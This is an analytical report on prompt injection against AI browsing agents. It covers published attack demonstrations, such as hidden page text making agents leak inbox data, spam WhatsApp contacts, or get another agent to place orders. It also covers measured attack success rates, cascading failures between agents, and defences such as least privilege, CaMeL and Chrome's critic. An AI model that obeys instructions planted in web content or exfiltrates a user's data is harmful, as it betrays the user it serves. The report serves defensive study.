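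That concentration helps the defenders too, because a developer can change an agent for all its users at once, while nobody can fix human gullibility that way. Blocking a particular phrase achieves little, since an attacker can reword it endlessly. Closing a route for sending data out, as vendors did in Willison's examples, stops every wording that relied on it. The sceptics therefore have a strong case that determined attackers will keep defeating models, but a weaker case for inferring that losses must be large.

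### Failures that appear only between agents

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a column that the security technologist Bruce Schneier reposted on his website, describes a hypothetical disaster in July 2028. A minor bug hits a major internet provider, and companies' agents rent servers from other cloud firms. Agents at those firms interpret the rush as a possible cyberattack and lock out new customers. Other companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose blackouts. Connected cars pull over and block ambulances, while small investors' trading agents follow one another's moves until the authorities close the markets.

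No one attacks anything in this story, and every agent does what its owner built it to do. Testing any one of them alone would reveal nothing wrong. The column compares the risk to a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. The story is fiction, so it shows at most that such a failure is conceivable.

Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, survey more deliberate failures and argue that a compromise can travel along a chain of delegation. For example, a user's agent might ask a software travel agent to compare hotels. The travel agent reads a hostile page and writes a summary that includes the line "this hotel requires a passport number to hold the room". The user's agent never visits the hostile page, but it may well send the passport number because the line comes from a service it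 has reason to trust.

The underlying problem, losing track of where text came from, can also occur within a single agent. The University of Washington researchers found that some agentic browsers mixed information from different sites in their memory. In their example, a Reddit page contains a request for the agent to post the user's bank number on its next visit to Reddit. The agent may refuse at the time, but the request could succeed later, once it is in memory without a clear record of its source.

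Deng and colleagues think an agentic Web needs three things that a lone agent does not. Agents and services need identities that machines can check and explicit limits on what each may do for whom. Requests, summaries and tool results need a record of their origin. And someone must be able to quarantine a compromised agent, withdraw its permissions and repair the damage across many organisations. The survey also warns that tighter controls can make agents worse at working together, an effect it calls a "security tax".

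This premise matters least before 2029, because most agents will probably still be using sites built for people. Deng and colleagues describe secure agentic AI as being in its infancy but call a secure agentic Web "within reach". Agents don't need to talk to each other to cause a cascade. In the column's story, they react to ordinary signals such as server demand and share prices. But a cascade of that size would also need agents in charge of power grids and cloud capacity, a much larger role than booking hotels.

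### What sceptics would accept as ready

Sceptics who share these worries reach different conclusions, the mildest being that agents are not ready yet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, studied seven agentic browsers and found that a successful prompt injection could bypass the same-origin policy in several of them. Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", though they may be in time.

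Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider a browser ready if it keeps websites isolated from one another even when a prompt injection succeeds, and still lets the agent do useful work. In the riskier browsers, that isolation is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered safer met the standard mainly by letting their agents do less. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) similarly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

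OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. But the report is about what happens after an injection succeeds, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers should plan for injections to succeed.

A stronger objection is that the safeguard they asked for may already exist. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) presents SOPGuard, a system that applies the same-origin policy to an agent's actions in an open-source browser. SOPGuard removed all violations on its researchers' own benchmark, with no significant loss of usefulness, and increased running time by 2% to 6%. *SPIDES* (2026) argues that the policy is the wrong main safeguard for agents because it requires approval when harmless information moves between sites and can miss theft within one site. In one test case, a private message on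 a social network instructs the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The policy allows this because the address and the profile are on the same site.

In December 2025, analysts at the consultancy Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen credentials, expensive mistaken purchases, and employees having the browser complete their security training.

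Dennis Xu, one of the analysts, repeated the advice in January 2026 in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. A Japanese translation, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (2026), repeated it unchanged in February. Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. Xu would accept AI browsers once the tools mature, their makers prove that the safeguards work, and companies have rules for governing them. He advises companies that want to start earlier to review the cloud service behind the browser, then run a pilot with staff who understand AI, on low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

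Proof that agents are ready may be slow to arrive. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, gave Perplexity's Comet its highest autonomy rating but found no third-party safety testing of it.

Gartner expects the ban to end. In April 2026, it predicted that by 2028 more than half of enterprises would stop paying for AI that merely assists and would favour systems with delegated authority to carry out work (Gartner, 2026). Because these systems would operate within set policies, the forecast doesn't contradict the ban on today's browsers, but it suggests that Gartner thinks the wait will be short. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile even now because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Google Cloud has since offered Chrome's browsing agent to eligible business customers in the United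 States.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take the most absolute position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, the highest level, can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance. They see no clear benefit in that level and many foreseeable harms, because developers can no longer anticipate what the system might do.

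This position leaves room for an agentic Web. The hotel agent, which picks from a fixed list of tools, sits one level below the top, and Mitchell and colleagues think such systems can offer a reasonable balance of benefit and risk. They would want reliable ways for people to override an agent and methods for verifying that it can't escape its limits, and they would never accept an agent that leaves people unable to say no.

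The boundary of the top level is harder to settle. Coding agents already write and run new code every day, and Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several types of customer. If such agents count as fully autonomous, developers have already ignored the warning. If they don't, because they work within limits people set, the ban covers much less than the paper's title suggests.

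Their warning about trust also applies to the hotel agent. They argue that a system that is right most of the time is more likely to be trusted when it is wrong. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet both rely on the user to approve each purchase, and someone who has approved forty correct bookings may not read the forty-first carefully.

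## How often hostile web content takes control of agents

Researchers have studied attacks on agents from hostile web content in two ways. Some attack finished products, which shows what a thief could get out of an agent. Others attack a model many times and count the successes. Two security companies report breaking every agentic browser they tested, while the newest models resist almost every attack in their developers' tests. Most of this gap comes from differences in what the tests count. There is much less evidence on how many hostile pages agents meet in ordinary use, and the risk depends heavily on that number.

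### Attacks on finished products

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a set of test websites and checked by hand what the agents in seven browsers would read and do. Many of the tests used frames, which display part of another site inside a web page. Most advertisements are displayed this way. The same-origin policy stops the page and the frame from reading each other, but ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read both at once. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read the frames.

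In any of those four browsers, an agent that obeys a hostile instruction can move private data from one site to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed such a theft only on Atlas, where a hostile page could take data from a frame inside it, and a hostile frame could take data from the page around it. The second is more worrying because an advertiser controls what goes in its frame. The other three agents refused a simple instruction written on the page. The researchers did not try more sophisticated instructions because they were testing the browser around the model, not the model itself.

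The researchers also reported smaller problems. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could both read a password that the page displayed as dots. Comet, one of the browsers that mixed information from different sites in memory, answered a question about a fictional Alice using pages the researchers had visited earlier. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's website, last updated in April, instead advises caution, and warns most strongly about Claude for Chrome because that extension can run its own code inside web pages.

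Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented more than 20 security issues in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026). In one demonstration, the researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign them up for a newsletter, and the agent sent a message to every contact in the logged-in WhatsApp account. Gulf News's *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* adds that the message asked each recipient to sign up too, so the attack could have spread.

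In another demonstration, Atlas added a shipping address to an Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's controls stopped it from paying, as NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports, but Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, then placed the order at Atlas's request. Nobody had compromised Rufus, which carried out what looked like a request from the customer. In this small example of agents dealing with agents, the safeguard in one did not protect the user from what the two did together.

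The attacks on Claude's Chrome extension had worse outcomes. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, a user who only asked for a summary of recent emails could lose the contents of their inbox, have every file in Google Drive shared with the attacker, and lose control of their Slack and X accounts. A spending cap would not prevent any of these harms.

Zenity has a commercial interest in these results, and it announced $125 million in new funding the same week. But the companies it tested have not said that the attacks were fabricated. They disagree about what needs fixing, and Zenity (2026) wrote that some vendors patched quickly while others regarded the behaviour as intended. SecurityWeek reported that the flaws in Atlas and Claude's extension remained unpatched, while OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. Both may be right, since an update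 can stop many attacks without changing the design that makes them possible. Anthropic classed the reports as "informative", which usually means that no immediate fix is needed.

OpenAI had already announced that it would close Atlas, and did so on 9 August, four days after the talk. It moved the browsing agent into a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and into the ChatGPT desktop app, and said that the stronger protections carried over to the app. Results for Atlas are now evidence about a design more than about a product anyone can use. The closure does not clearly reduce the risk, though. An extension works inside the browser where people already have their accounts open, and the University of Washington researchers were most worried about an extension.

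Zenity's researchers said that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they tested, and that the others were easier to compromise. LayerX, another security company, tested six products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, and got sensitive information out of all of them. Only one vendor had successfully fixed the problem, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*.

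Demonstrations like these show that skilled people can break a product. They are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because the researchers could try as many times as they liked and needed only one success. Measuring the success rate requires running the same kind of attack many times and reporting the failures too.

### Rates for agentic browsers

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026) tested whether hostile text on one page could make an agent leak private data from another. In each run, a user first had the agent handle private information on one page, such as a bank account or an airline booking. The agent then went to a second page, where an attacker had placed hostile text, to do something harmless like posting a comment. An attack counted as successful only if exactly the private data the attacker wanted appeared on the second page, so partial leaks didn't count.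 The tests paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public page, for fifty pairings in total.

Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or about two thirds. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are very high for products on sale to the public, and the attacker used only text written by hand.

Controlling more of the page seems to have helped attackers a great deal. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker owned the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post. In the hotel errand, a fraudulent hotel's own site is like the form, and a guest's review on a reputable booking site is like the GitHub comment. An agent that used only well-known sites would therefore be safer, but still at substantial risk.

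The two-thirds figure overstates the danger of an ordinary visit to a hostile page, because in every run the agent had already seen something worth stealing and the hostile text asked for exactly that. An agent that had only looked up restaurants would have nothing worth stealing. The researchers had to operate Atlas and Comet manually, so they did only three runs for each pairing on those browsers, and the totals are more reliable than any single pairing. The use of mostly synthetic pages is a smaller limitation than it seems, because the researchers also tested saved copies of real pages on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and its leak rate with GPT-5.4 ranged from 40% to 98%.

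BrowserOS also leaked private data without an attacker. The researchers put a private page in a frame inside a public one, then asked the agent to summarise the public page and write the summary into a text box on it. The agent copied private data into the box every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the two pages were separate and neither contained hostile text. The failure is narrow, but a defence that looks only for malicious instructions would miss it.

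### Rates for models

Attack success rates against models have fallen quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. According to OwnYourAI, the attack success rate was 1% with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

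Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts, without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The 1% and 17.8% figures come from tests with different tasks, attackers and protections. A model's score on one doesn't predict its score on the other, so the difference doesn't show that Claude became much worse in three months.

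Comparisons are more reliable within a single test. The security company Gray Swan runs one that gives attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026 they succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the lowest rate yet on the benchmark, and in July 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. On browser tasks in Anthropic's own software, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with the model, describes prompt injection as the area of agentic safety where Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor.

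OpenAI also reports progress, though less precisely. Its safety overview describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 had become better at resisting attacks that a user types directly. But the model's results on attacks hidden in outside content, which are the relevant ones for a Web agent, still left an agent's security depending on the permissions and controls around the model.

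Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. An attack that works 2% of the time would have about a 7% chance of failing in all 129 trials if they were independent. A common statistical rule sets the plausible upper limit on the success rate at three divided by the number of trials, or about 2.3% here. This limit assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, which nobody can check in advance.

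Surprisingly, Opus 5 resisted every attack in its browser test, while Comet leaked most of the time with Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model. Part of the reason is that Sonnet 4.6 is older and cheaper. Comet is also Perplexity's product, with its own harness and instructions to the model, whereas Anthropic was testing its own software. The attacks differed as well. Users choosing an agent would rarely know any of this, and they can't infer how safe a product is from the model maker's best score.

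Cheap models are a particular concern, because companies need them to offer agents to hundreds of millions of people. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. When the hostile text was in an imitation Reddit thread, the larger model leaked in about 20% of runs and the smaller one in about 60%, averaged over the ten kinds of private page. Using the larger model did not help on the imitation Google Forms, where it leaked almost every time.

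These studies also leave out some of the most important products, including Meta's Muse, which launched in September after all of the product tests had taken place. Muse's design differs enough that Atlas's results may not apply to it, but nobody should assume that it does better until outsiders have attacked it as thoroughly as they attacked Atlas.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks people knew about when they wrote it. Developers can see those attacks, or similar ones, while they train the model and tune its filters. A defence can then score well by recognising familiar wording, without getting better at telling a user's instructions from a stranger's.

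In the BrowserOS experiments, hand-written attacks in the imitation Reddit thread succeeded against GPT-5.4 20% of the time. When an automated system revised the hostile text after each attempt, the rate rose to about 54%. The rate for extracting private data from a bank's page rose from 27% to 65%. The browser and model were the same in both tests, so a buyer who saw only the earlier figures would have badly underestimated the risk. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues also raised success rates against most of the published defences they tested.

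Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, which developers report inconsistently. "1%" can mean that one attempt in a hundred works, or that an attacker with 100 attempts at each environment succeeds in one environment out of a hundred, which implies a much stronger defence. Gray Swan's 2.0% is the second kind of figure, with 15 attempts allowed. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.13% of the time. But an attacker on the open Web doesn't have to stop at 15, and 100 such attempts would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once.

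Fixed tests are still useful for measuring progress. Gray Swan ran the same test on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence that the newer model is harder to fool. It is much weaker evidence that a criminal's success rate would be 2.0%, particularly after a month of studying that model.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In 2026, Google looked for attacks outside the laboratory by scanning public archives of the Web for prompt injections. It found that malicious ones had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple every year.

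The 32% rise doesn't show how common such content is, since it could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from a million to 1.32 million. A few busy authors could also produce a change of that size in three months. A public archive holds only what a crawler can collect, so it would miss hostile text in emails, private messages and pages behind a login, where several of Zenity's attacks began. The scan is reasonable evidence that people are experimenting with these attacks, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent will encounter one.

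Criminals have clearly started to target agents through routes other than web pages. Zenity found an active campaign that stole credentials through agent skills, which are packages of instructions that people install to teach an agent a new task. The affected skills had well over a million installs in total. Vercel, which ran the registry, and GitHub removed them within hours of Zenity's report. The number of victims may be lower than the number of installs, since one developer can install a skill many times and some copies may never have run.

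Confirmed losses from hostile web pages are harder to find, and none of the product tests identified a real customer who had lost money this way. The University of Washington researchers used their own accounts, and the benchmark for agentic browsers used invented users. According to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026), Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

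The lack of known large-scale attacks gives supporters of an agentic Web some comfort. Zenity reported its Atlas findings to OpenAI in January and published them in August, and if the flaws were easy to exploit for profit, somebody would probably have done so at scale by now. But there are at least two other explanations. Gulf News described the use of agentic browsers as modest, partly because they are slow, and criminals have little reason to target the few people who use them when ordinary phishing still works on everyone else. Theft by prompt injection may also be hard to notice, because the bank and the email provider see a logged-in user taking permitted actions, and the victim may never connect the theft to a page that an agent read a week earlier.

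The absence of known losses suggests that the danger was small in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2029, because attacks would be a hundred times as profitable with a hundred times as many users.

### What a 1% success rate would mean

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agent reads 20 pages a day, or 7,300 a year, that one page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a hostile page takes control of the agent 1% of the time. The agent would encounter an average of 0.73 hostile pages a year, so about 0.7% of users would have their agent hijacked in a year. If 100 million people used such agents, about 730,000 of them would be affected each year.

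The estimate changes in proportion to each input as long as the risk stays small. If a better model cut the attack success rate to 0.1%, there would be 73,000 victims. If hostile pages were ten times as common, there would be about 7 million. At the two-thirds success rate measured on Atlas, around 38% of users would have their agents hijacked in a year, assuming the agent always has something the attacker wants.

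Suppose also that the number of hostile pages kept tripling each year. After three years they would be about 28 times as common, or roughly one page in 360. An agent would then meet about 20 a year, and if 1% of attacks succeeded, about 18% of users would have their agents hijacked each year. Google's three months of data can't support a forecast like that, but under these assumptions the success rate would have to fall about 28-fold to keep the number of victims constant.

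A low success rate per attempt also gives little protection to someone an attacker targets repeatedly, such as a company's finance director whose agent reads their email. If each of 100 emails has an independent 1% chance of taking control of the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Assuming that attempts are independent is pessimistic. Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it was operating a computer. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts, but it took 200. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is less likely to succeed on the next attempt than on the first. The 63% is therefore closer to an upper limit for an attacker who doesn't learn from failure, though one who does can exceed it.

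Attacks on different users are not independent either. A 1% rate could mean that any hostile page works on one visit in a hundred, or that one hostile page in a hundred works on nearly everyone who uses the same agent. Both cases average 730,000 victims a year, but in the second the victims may come in bursts, when a page that works appears on a popular site and stays there until the developer notices. Insurers generally find such losses much harder to cover, and Zenity's self-spreading WhatsApp message suggests that a burst could grow without a popular site.

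It is also hard to show by testing that an agent's attack success rate is acceptably low. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, keeping hijacks below 10,000 a year among 100 million users would require a rate below about 0.014%. By the same statistical rule that gives 2.3% for 129 clean scenarios, a developer would need about 22,000 independent trials without a successful attack to show that its agent was that safe, and would need to repeat them whenever attackers developed a new technique.

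## Whether limits on an agent's powers can keep it safe

No realistic amount of testing can show that an agent will never obey a hostile page, so some developers and security researchers restrict what the agent can read, send or buy, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes deceive it. They agree with the sceptics that the model can't be the main barrier to attacks, but they think that with the right limits people can already use agents for some errands. Their case for limited deployment depends on whether the limits prevent serious harm without making the agent useless.

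The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group founded by leading AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A deterministic control is a fixed rule, such as a list of the only sites the agent's software can contact, and it works the same way however persuasive the hostile text is. A probabilistic control, such as a second model that looks for attacks, is right only most of the time. The Forum recommends keeping some deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning, where no text can override them. It also acknowledges that these controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness.

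### Fewer privileges for each errand

Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, comes from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an agent planning a user's trip to Paris. In the example, a compromised flight-search tool returns results that include an instruction to authorise a $500 payment. The paper proposes a long-lived agent that keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each errand, this agent starts a temporary one, gives it only the data required for that errand, and discards it afterwards. A temporary agent searching for flights would have no card details, so it couldn't make the payment even if it tried to follow the instruction.

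A login usually lets an agent do much more than its task requires. An agent may need the user's travel account to book a hotel, but the same login also lets it cancel next month's flights. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about companies, where a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. That would be enough to find a hotel, and often to book one as a guest.

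Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the principle into a test that developers can apply to a design. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers harmful actions that leak no data. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

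Meta gives the hypothetical example of a travel assistant that searches the Web and holds the user's private information. Meta therefore restricts its actions. A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant visits only Web addresses that trusted sources return, never ones it constructs itself. An agent may also switch between permitted combinations of powers during a session, for example by researching on the open Web and then losing its outside connection before it opens private systems.

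Muse, which Meta launched less than a year later, can have all three properties at once. Under Meta's own rule, its safety then depends on the user's approvals and on the Sentinel, the second agent that checks what leaves the machine. Most useful personal agents will probably rely on the same exception, so the rule's value depends heavily on how good those checks are.

### Keeping the planner away from the page

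A more precise approach divides the agent. In 2023, Willison proposed the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one language model plans and acts and another reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds data tracking. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the Web. It writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted pages and returns values such as a price. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. A plan for the hotel errand might look roughly like this, with invented tool names:

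```
hotels = search_hotels("Chicago", nights=2)
for h in hotels:
    h.total  = reader("Nightly price with all fees?", h.page)
    h.rating = reader("Average guest rating?", h.page)
best = highest_rated(h for h in hotels if h.total < 200)
book(best, guest=user.name, dates=user.dates)
```

If a hotel's page tells agents to open the guest's inbox, the page may completely mislead the reader, but the reader can't open anything. The planner never sees the page, and the program contains no line that opens the inbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted information determines which tool calls are possible and in what order. Untrusted text can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program follows.

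An attacker could still corrupt the values, for example by getting the reader to return the wrong recipient for a payment. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their records. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is code that inspects these records and allows or refuses the call. One example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues refuses to send money if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Their extension of CaMeL also checks the whole plan against some rules in advance, so it can catch a forbidden last step before the earlier ones run.

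CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, showed that a program could leak a fact about a private bank balance through a variable that it leaves unchanged, because CaMeL marks a variable as private only when the program assigns to it. They built an agent whose software comes with machine-checked proofs against such leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts the user's initial request, so someone who pastes a hotel's message into the request would show the planner any hostile text it contains.

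### How Chrome restricts its agent

A browsing agent often can't choose its next step until it has seen the current page. The planner in Chrome's agent therefore reads web pages, and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that this makes the planner "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google puts restrictions around the planner instead of keeping web pages from it.

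A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's raw content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to try something else and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

Chrome also limits which sites, or "origins", the agent can use. An origin is the unit that the same-origin policy keeps separate. In Parker's design, each task has a set of origins that the agent may read and a set where it may also click and type. A gating function, which has no access to web content either, decides which origins are relevant. The model never receives a frame from an origin outside these sets, so an advertisement in such a frame couldn't reach it. A fixed check also stops the model from visiting web addresses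 it has made up, which prevents it from leaking stolen text hidden in an address.

According to Cybersecurity360, an Italian trade publication, the origin sets are deterministic, unlike the critic, which is a model. That is only partly reassuring, because Chrome enforces the sets strictly but uses a variant of the critic to decide whether a new origin is relevant before adding it.

Google's first release is simpler than the full design and tracks only the sites where the agent can act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome read a page and the frames inside it together. Cybersecurity360 points out that their tests came before Google had refined the origin sets, so they are weak evidence about the full design. There is also little evidence that the full design works. Parker described Google's automated attacks on the agent and its rewards of up to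 $20,000 for outsiders who break the agent's boundaries, but gave no figures for how often the defences fail.

### The hotel booking under each design

Suppose a Chicago hotel's web page hides two passages. One tells any AI agent to open the user's inbox and paste the newest message into the "special requests" box. The other falsely states that rooms cost $170 with no extra fees, that guests rate the hotel 4.9 out of 5, and that the better hotel next door has closed. The user is logged in to email and a travel account, and has a saved card.

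If an unrestricted agent obeys the first passage, nothing stops it from sending the message to the hotel. The page could also have contained instructions to book a $900 suite or email the user's whole address book. The possible damage depends on what the user's logged-in accounts allow and has little to do with booking a hotel.

In Chrome's design, the planner might also be misled by the passage and propose opening the inbox. But the email site isn't in the task's set of sites, so Chrome runs the relevance check, which compares the proposed site with the request for a hotel room and will probably reject the proposal. If the attack reaches the payment page, Chrome is supposed to pause and ask the user to approve or finish the purchase.

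Now suppose the user had added, "use the loyalty number from last year's confirmation email". The agent may then read the email site, because it is relevant to the errand, and may type into the hotel's form. The origin sets now allow the transfer the attacker wants. The critic would have to detect that the text going into the form was a private message and not a loyalty number, and it might not have enough information to do so. The theft within a single site that *SPIDES* describes is similar, because that attack also stays within the permitted boundaries.

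A CaMeL-style agent does better on the longer errand. Its plan would include a line that extracts the loyalty number from last year's email, and the hotel's page cannot change that line into one that copies the newest message. The policy checks make the booking harder, because the agent learned of the hotel from the open Web, and a strict policy would block it from sending the hotel the guest's name or money unless the user first approved the choice.

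The false claims about price and rating could succeed in all three designs, because accepting them doesn't break any rule. The user asked the agent to choose a hotel using what hotels and booking sites publish, and one of them lied. Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer. CaMeL does leave less room for a page to mislead the agent. The plan above extracts only a price and a rating from each page, so the story about the hotel next door would have no effect, whereas it might mislead a planner that reads the whole page. A better plan would take the rating from an independent booking site and the price from the final checkout total.

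The problem gets worse when agents work from screenshots. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a CaMeL-style agent that clicks and types. Its planner can't see the screen, so it writes instructions in advance for events such as a cookie notice appearing. They showed that a hostile advertisement could make the model that reads the screen report something false, which sent the agent down a legitimate branch of its plan to a site the attacker had chosen. They call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but some attacks got past both.

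Steering an agent toward a poor choice is usually much less serious than theft, but limits on the agent's powers would do little to prevent it. A guest who ends up in a mediocre hotel at $215 a night loses some money and perhaps some comfort. The loss would be larger if the agent were choosing a pension fund or a surgeon.

### What the limits cost

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks that use simulated email, banking, messaging and travel tools. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the tools return, and the benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance.

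Later studies found similar security but a greater loss in completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with such defences complete up to 30% fewer tasks than undefended agents. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own, looser design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Its developers had an interest in a favourable comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so the exact gap may be unreliable.

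Limiting an agent's powers makes it fail at some tasks, for two main reasons. First, a planner that can't see its data has to write code without knowing what the data looks like. If nobody has documented whether a search tool returns prices as numbers or as text, the program may crash. Second, policies block some legitimate tasks. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, which is also what an attacker who can edit the file would want.

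Peters-Gill and colleagues tested separate planning alone, with no policies, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that better models will handle separate planning better, but a 13-point drop is still a large disadvantage for a company whose competitors don't plan this way.

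Even the best models may still need these limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of AgentDojo without any such limits, but they warn that the perfect score may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength. In the *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tests, Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked private data in about two thirds of runs.

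The burden is greater for agents that use screens. The plans that Foerster and colleagues generated needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because the planner had to anticipate every possible pop-up and page-load failure. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, based on solving 62 of 109 tasks with five attempts at each. With one attempt, the system solved 31. The lower figure is more relevant to shopping, because an agent can't book five hotel rooms and keep the best one, unless developers find a way to pick the best plan before running it. The planners date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

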